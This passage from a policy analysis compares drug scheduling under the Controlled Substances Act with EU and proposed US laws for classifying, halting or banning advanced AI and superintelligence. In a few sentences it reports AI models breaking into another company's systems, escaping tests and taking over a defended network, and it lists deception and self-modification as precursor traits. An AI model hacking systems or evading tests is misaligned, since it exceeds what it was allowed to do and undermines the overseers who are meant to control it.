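As with Schedule I, officials have seldom loosened or removed controls on drugs in the other schedules unless a company had a product to sell. When no company owns a drug, there is rarely anyone to pay for the studies and lawyers. Naloxegol, which treats the constipation that opioid painkillers cause, started in Schedule II because chemists can derive it from opium. The DEA removed it in 2015, a few months after the FDA approved it. Fenfluramine, a diet drug that its makers withdrew in 1997, later proved useful against a severe childhood epilepsy, and the DEA removed it from Schedule IV in 2022.

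A permanent listing has no expiry date, and the Act does not require officials to review it. Temporary orders also tend to become permanent. The DEA proposed a permanent listing for the cannabinoid CUMYL-PEGACLONE on the day it extended the temporary one, and issued the final rule in May 2026. Treaties can also keep a drug listed. When a drug is added to the 1971 treaty's lists, the DEA explained in that rule, HHS must check that American controls meet the treaty's requirements.

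Officials have their own reasons for leaving a drug in its current schedule. If they loosen the controls and people die, everyone can see the mistake, but few people notice when controls prevent a treatment from being developed. Loosening controls can also be disruptive. Schauer (2026), in *DEA's Approach To Marijuana Rescheduling Is Creating Deep Uncertainty*, fears that the partial rescheduling of marijuana will split some states' suppliers into two markets, each too small to survive.

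Another reason AI listings would probably last too long is that the developer of a two-year-old model normally has something newer to sell and would have little interest in paying to get the old one off the list. Hospitals or researchers who still relied on it might care more, but they would have less money. The list would gradually fill with obsolete models, and people would take it less seriously.

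Regular reviews would therefore be useful for permanent listings as well as emergency ones. At each review, officials should ask whether freely available models can already do whatever made the listed one dangerous. If they can, the listing probably restricts lawful users without protecting anyone. A drawback of this test is that one reckless release abroad could get a whole set of American models delisted, though keeping them listed would not undo the release.

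### Preventing a first creation

Nearly all of this evidence is about suppressing a drug trade that already has customers, sellers and stocks. A control on that trade succeeds to the extent that fewer people come to harm. By that standard the 1995 closures were worthwhile, even though they worked for only a short time. A ban on superintelligence, by contrast, aims to stop anyone from making the first one.

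In some ways that is easier. There is no stock to seize and no group of dependent users. Few companies could attempt it, and they have investors, staff and buildings to lose, unlike most traffickers. When Commerce restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic complied by shutting off both models for everyone. The closest parallel in drug law is the fall in new fentanyl variants after the class order, which suggests a ban can discourage people from inventing something they could not legally sell.

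Halving hospital admissions was a major success for drug policy, but a ban on superintelligence projects would have to achieve much more. Suppose ten projects each have an independent 10% chance of creating a superintelligence in the next five years. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If a ban stops half of them, the chance falls only to 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. To get the chance down to 10%, the ban would have to stop nine of the ten.

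Stopping the leading American companies could delay a first superintelligence by more than the three to seven months that separate open-weight models from closed ones today. That lag measures how quickly other developers reach a point the leaders have already passed. Those developers can train on the leaders' outputs, hire their staff and read their papers, and they know the goal is achievable. If the leaders stopped short of superintelligence, their rivals would have no finished example to copy. The length of the extra delay depends on how well those rivals can do their own research, which benchmark comparisons do not measure.

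## AI laws and bills that already give classification to an agency

The European Union already has a procedure for officials to classify a particular AI model as dangerous. Between July and December 2026, members of the US Congress published at least five bills or drafts that would let a federal department halt a model. The European procedure is the closest to drug scheduling, because it ends in both a decision about a named model and a public list.

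### Designation under the EU AI Act

Article 51 of the AI Act creates a category of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model falls into this category if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has such capabilities. The European Commission can also designate a model trained with fewer operations if it finds that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact.

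Under Article 52, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, so the notice can arrive before training ends. The developer can attach evidence that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. If the Commission finds the evidence too weak, the model stays in the category. The developer therefore has the burden of proof for models above the threshold, while the Commission has it for models below, as the DEA does for every new drug in ordinary scheduling.

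For a model below the threshold, the Commission applies the criteria in Annex XIII:

- the number of weights
- the quality or size of the training data
- training compute, or a substitute such as cost, time or energy
- the types of input and output, such as text or biological sequences
- results on benchmarks and evaluations, including autonomy and access to tools
- reach in the European market, which the law presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users
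- the number of registered end users

None of these criteria depends on whether anyone has misused the model, so the Commission can act without the record of abuse that the DEA needs even in an emergency. But only the evaluation results give much information about what a model can do. The last two criteria make a model's popularity a reason for stricter treatment, and the DEA used marijuana's popularity in the same way.

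The scientific evidence can come from a panel of independent experts. Under Article 90, the panel can send the Commission's AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the Union or meets the conditions for the category. The alert must state the facts and reasons. The Commission may then investigate the model, designate it, or do nothing. The panel also can't block a designation, so it has less power than HHS has over drugs.

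A developer with new and detailed reasons can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months, and again six months after each refusal. This route to removal is more regular than the CSA's, but only the developer can use it, whereas any interested party can petition the DEA.

Because the Act compares a model with the best ones available, a model can lose its high-impact status as rivals improve, even though its own capabilities haven't changed. This makes sense if the danger comes from being ahead of everyone's defences, but less sense if the model can help someone build a weapon.

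Designation is also much milder than Schedule I. The developer must test the model, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents. The Commission can ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The power to fine began only in August 2026, so there is little experience to judge the procedure by.

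### Who may rewrite the definition

Any definition of dangerous AI will need revision. The European Commission can itself change the EU AI Act's compute threshold and Annex XIII criteria. A change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' Council objects within three months, and either body can extend that period by another three months.

By contrast, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), a US bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would require Congress to approve any new definition proposed by the Energy Secretary before it took effect. The bill's own definition covers systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

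S. 2938 is mainly a testing bill. The Energy Department would have 90 days to set up an evaluation programme, and developers would have to take part and hand over details of a model's training and design. Deploying a system without complying would bring a fine of at least $1 million a day. Within 360 days the department would recommend a permanent system of oversight. The options run from licensing and a new agency to nationalisation, according to *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, a favourable analysis by MIRI, a research institute that warns of human extinction from AI. The tests are meant to inform Congress, which would keep the power to classify.

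The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, had gone further in a 2024 model bill, which sorted AI systems into four tiers (low, medium, high and extremely high concern) and let the administrator of a new agency update the tiers. This bill is the closest to the CSA, under which a scheduling order takes effect without action by Congress.

Congress couldn't copy the European compromise, because the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that one chamber may not overturn an executive decision by its own vote. Both chambers have to pass a measure and send it to the president, who can veto it. An American statute must therefore either let the agency revise its definitions alone or require a new law for every revision, and a definition that depends on a new law will often be out of date. Congress took more than seven years to make the fentanyl class permanent, although few members objected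 to controlling fentanyl. It could reduce the delay by committing in advance to a quick yes-or-no vote on each proposal, as it has done for trade agreements.

### What counts as superintelligence

S. 2938 also defines superintelligence, as does the ban Sanders and Casar proposed. They announced the ban in early September 2026 and published the bill, with somewhat different wording, on September 23.

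| Text | What makes a system superintelligent |
|---|---|
| S. 2938 | It can work alone for long periods on broad goals, and match or exceed people at most tasks, and potentially change itself in ways that could escape human control |
| Sanders and Casar's first summary | It matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, or it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | It beats people at most tasks, or it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity |

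*Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes the bill's wording. Changing a "broad range" of tasks to most tasks helps a little, since a court can ask whether a system has passed more than half of them, but someone still has to write the list. Changing "matches" to "beats" makes more difference, because the first summary would have banned artificial general intelligence as well as superintelligence. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) explains that artificial general intelligence would equal human reasoning, while people generally use "superintelligence" for AI that surpasses even that.

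A system that does most office work better than people do but cannot alter itself would not be superintelligent under S. 2938, which requires all three properties, but would be under the Sanders and Casar bill, which requires only one of two. S. 2938 uses its stricter definition to determine what the Energy Department should study, while the Sanders and Casar bill uses its looser one to determine who may go to prison for 20 years. A drafter would normally want the stricter definition for the criminal penalty and the looser one for the study.

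Britain has a bill with the same aim. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports that the campaign group ControlAI drafted it and that Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it as a private member's bill. Such bills very rarely become law.

### Precursors and the pause

Sanders and Casar also address warning signs, because a ban on superintelligence may come too late if officials wait for a finished system. Casar told reporters that the bill bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. Stan describes self-modification as something the new department would watch for, and according to Sanders and Casar's summary, the department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. A developer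 would need to know whether a model with one of these traits is illegal at once or only has to be corrected.

The CSA uses "immediate precursor" much more narrowly. Officials must designate the chemical by regulation, after finding that it is the main compound used to make a listed drug, that it is an immediate step in making the drug, and that controlling it is necessary to limit production. They can then put the chemical in the same schedule as the drug or a milder one. In 2010 the DEA designated ANPP, a chemical that illegal laboratories were turning into fentanyl, and put it in Schedule II with fentanyl.

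Chemists know that ANPP can be made into fentanyl, but nobody knows whether a model that can deceive people is on its way to becoming superintelligent. Any chatbot can write a convincing lie for a novelist, so without a threshold, the deception criterion would cover nearly every product on the market. The ability to help with weapons is a good reason to restrict a model, but that ability is dangerous whether or not the model could later become superintelligent. Self-modification best fits the CSA's term "immediate precursor", because a system that can improve itself might reach superintelligence without further human work. The bill would still have to distinguish a model that redesigns its own training from an ordinary coding agent that edits its settings file.

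The bill would also pause work on "advanced" AI, which it defines as systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. The pause would start immediately and end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued rules. After that, Stan reports, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. The company would have to submit its plans before development and get final approval before public release.

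This gives the people who run the department much control over how long the pause lasts. A president who wanted to prolong it could leave senior posts empty, and one who wanted to end it could fill them quickly and issue weak rules. As in New Zealand's law on psychoactive products, the practical effect would depend on something the statute leaves open. It would help if Congress set a deadline and minimum contents for the rules.

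The department would have cabinet rank and would judge systems and enforce the ban. A board of experts would give independent scientific and technical advice, which the department could ignore. The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders says violators would face prison and a "corporate death penalty", and compares the prison terms with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

### Who could stop a model

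A group of senators led by Mitt Romney proposed an AI review office in the Commerce Department in *To establish the Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office* (U.S. Congress, 2024). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three later bills that would each create a new regulator inside Commerce to run evaluations. Each bill would also let the government block a dangerous model. They differ on who does the testing and whether release requires permission.

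The SAFE AI Act, by Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before they are released or deployed internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. A law limited to products for sale would not cover models used only internally.

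The draft also lets CAISI, the testing centre in the Commerce Department, make companies "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development. CAISI could also require set levels of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that it could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Drug scheduling has no similar power, since the DEA can limit how much of a drug a factory makes but cannot limit how quickly chemists learn to make stronger ones.

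The SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce Secretary emergency halting powers almost at once, but most of its other provisions would wait 18 months. That order is more useful than the CSA's, in which the emergency power came last, but 18 months is still a long gap. At AISI's estimated doubling rate, AI would be able to complete hacking tasks about 14 times as long by the end of it. Until then, the Secretary would have to issue any emergency orders without safety standards to judge models against.

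Targeted News Service dates Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act to 3 December 2026, a day after the SAFE sponsors published their draft text. MONITOR is a licensing law that would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Private verification organisations would do the testing. Like FDA approval, and unlike drug scheduling, the law would bar release by default.

The FRONTIER Act also relies on private verifiers, and it sets no binding federal safety standards. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it in July with four cosponsors from both parties. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, notes that the bill came only seven weeks after a 269-page discussion draft. Obernolte has not formally supported Trahan's later revision.

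The July version would have left much of the detail to an agency. An Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have licensed the verifiers, set minimum contents for developers' safety plans and defined when a change to a model counts as a "substantial modification". According to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, the bill established that office in a single line of its definitions. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) adds that developers would have had to publish a report on each new or substantially modified model, and that penalties could have reached $1 million per violation per day.

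A separate bill from July would give the emergency power to Homeland Security, which could order the shutdown of AI systems that it considers capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. Its sponsors cited an incident in which OpenAI models broke into the AI company Hugging Face without anyone intending it. Combined with testing by CAISI, the bill would separate the tester from the enforcer, as drug law does.

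In September, Senate negotiators were also working on a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models and impose a duty of care on AI companies. The draft would have overridden state AI laws (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*), whereas the three Commerce bills leave stronger state laws in place.

### Asking a judge first

Anthropic had been circulating its own draft in Congress when Politico published it on 16 October 2026. The Next Web reported that under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators would not need a licence.

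This reverses the order in *Touby*, because the model would stay legal until the government persuaded a judge. Courts can grant urgent orders within days, so the hearing need not cause much delay. The difficulty is that the risk must be imminent. As with the CSA's emergency power, this requirement would exclude most training runs and many models with alarming test results.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, calls Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He argues that it could make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is now, and that passing it might keep stronger laws from being passed. He suspects that Anthropic put its business interests first, and the company would certainly benefit from a rule that makes models hard to block.

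The draft's one real advantage is prior court approval, which in June would have let Anthropic present its evidence about rival models before its customers lost Fable 5. It would also protect a company that the president disliked. Congress could keep court approval but lower the standard, for example by letting a judge freeze a release for a few weeks on reasonable suspicion while the testing body finished its work.

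### Six features compared

The table sets the texts beside the CSA. A dash marks a point that news coverage of a bill does not settle.

| Text | Stated criteria | Who finds the facts | Do the findings bind? | Emergency power | Near-copies | Expiry or removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSA | Eight factors and the findings for each schedule | HHS | HHS has a veto, and the force of its other findings is disputed | Two-year order, extendable by one | Analogues count as Schedule I | Anyone affected can petition, and temporary orders lapse |
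| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations, or Annex XIII | Commission, with alerts from a panel | No | No separate procedure, but the Commission can seek a withdrawal | New model if modified with over a third of the original compute | Developer can seek review every six months |
| Center for AI Policy's model bill | Four tiers of concern | The new agency | The same agency decides | Yes | – | Administrator can update the tiers |
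| S. 2938 | 10²⁶ operations | Energy Department | No, they inform Congress | None beyond the ban on deploying without testing | Superintelligence includes systems that are easy to modify into it | Congress must approve a new definition |
| Sanders and Casar | Superintelligence, precursor traits, 10²⁵ operations | New department, with an advisory board | No, the board only advises | Immediate pause | Summary covers systems that "can easily be modified" | Pause ends with staffing and rules, but the ban is permanent |
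| SAFE AI Act | Government safety standards | Government evaluators | No, the Secretary decides | Yes, almost at once | – | – |
| MONITOR Act | Conditions for approval | Private verifiers | – | Release already needs approval | – | – |
| FRONTIER Act | No binding federal safety standards | Private verifiers | – | Yes, in the July version | July version covers "substantially modified" models | – |
| Anthropic's draft | Imminent catastrophic risk | Evaluators without licences | No, a court decides | Court order | – | – |

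### What nobody has copied

The clearest omission from the AI laws and bills is a scientific veto like the one HHS has over drug scheduling. Their experts work for the official who decides, serve as advisers, or are private firms. The sponsors may have concluded that a veto is dangerous when the greater fear is that officials will do too little. But they also left out the opposite rule, a duty to act once testers make a specified finding. Under the SAFE AI Act, a Commerce Secretary could let a company release a model even after an evaluator reported that it had taken over a defended network.

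None of the American texts clearly creates an offence of dealing in a near-copy. Europe's compute rule and FRONTIER's "substantial modification" rule determine when a developer owes new duties, and both are written for developers who keep records. The Analogue Act, by contrast, applies to a stranger who copies someone else's product. The nearest equivalent is the phrase "can easily be modified" in S. 2938 and the Sanders and Casar summary, which covers a model that someone could alter but does not mention the altered version.

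These laws and bills also have no obvious equivalent of the CSA's temporary order, which expires. Sanders and Casar's pause lasts until the department is ready, however long that takes. The public has no equivalent of the CSA's right to petition. In Europe, an outside scientist who thinks the Commission has overlooked a model can write to the panel, but has no right to a reasoned answer.

The AI laws and bills don't require officials to weigh a model's usefulness, whereas the Controlled Substances Act requires them to consider whether a drug has an accepted medical use. Leaving out this requirement is probably an improvement for the most dangerous systems, but it would also let officials block other models without considering the people who depend on them.

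These gaps exist partly because most AI legislation grew out of company safety plans. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus that developers should adopt and publish such plans. A regulator that starts from a developer's plan has less need for a list, but it also has little power over someone who downloads a model and has no plan.

### The sponsors and their critics

In support of the SAFE AI Act, Jacobs argues that no industry should police itself, least of all one whose models have broken out of tests and hacked other companies. Maloy, a Republican, says more mildly that companies should show they have "done their homework" before wide release (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Casar defends the superintelligence ban on similar grounds, saying that other industries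 don't get to rely on voluntary commitments based on their own tolerance for risk.

In a September letter to Senate leaders, a coalition that includes Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Future of Life Institute called for, at a minimum, mandatory independent audits and binding safety standards set by the government rather than the companies (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). The SAFE AI Act would meet this minimum, but the revised FRONTIER Act would not, because it has no binding standards.

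FRONTIER's supporters think such standards would soon be obsolete. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI governance group Fathom, said in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that AI is hard to measure and changes faster than any law. He would prefer competing verifiers who are accountable for real-world results. Competition could well produce better tests than a government office with fixed methods, but if developers choose their verifiers, it could also reward the most lenient ones. The July bill called for rules on verifiers' funding and conflicts of interest to address this risk, and the system's success would depend largely on those rules.

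President Trump has objected to international control of AI and told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". On that view, any pause helps China. Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. His bill would make such an agreement a goal of US policy but would start the domestic pause without one. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, which signed the September letter, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

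An executive order of 2 June 2026 said that it authorised no mandatory licensing of new models, but ten days later the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that this restriction and other steps amount to licensing in practice. Hashim and colleagues see the MONITOR Act as a way to put the current approach into law. If they are right, the alternative to the bill is informal decisions with no published criteria, and even a company that dislikes the bill might reasonably prefer it.

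The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three Commerce bills with sponsors from both parties. Any of the American bills that has not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it, and could revise it first.
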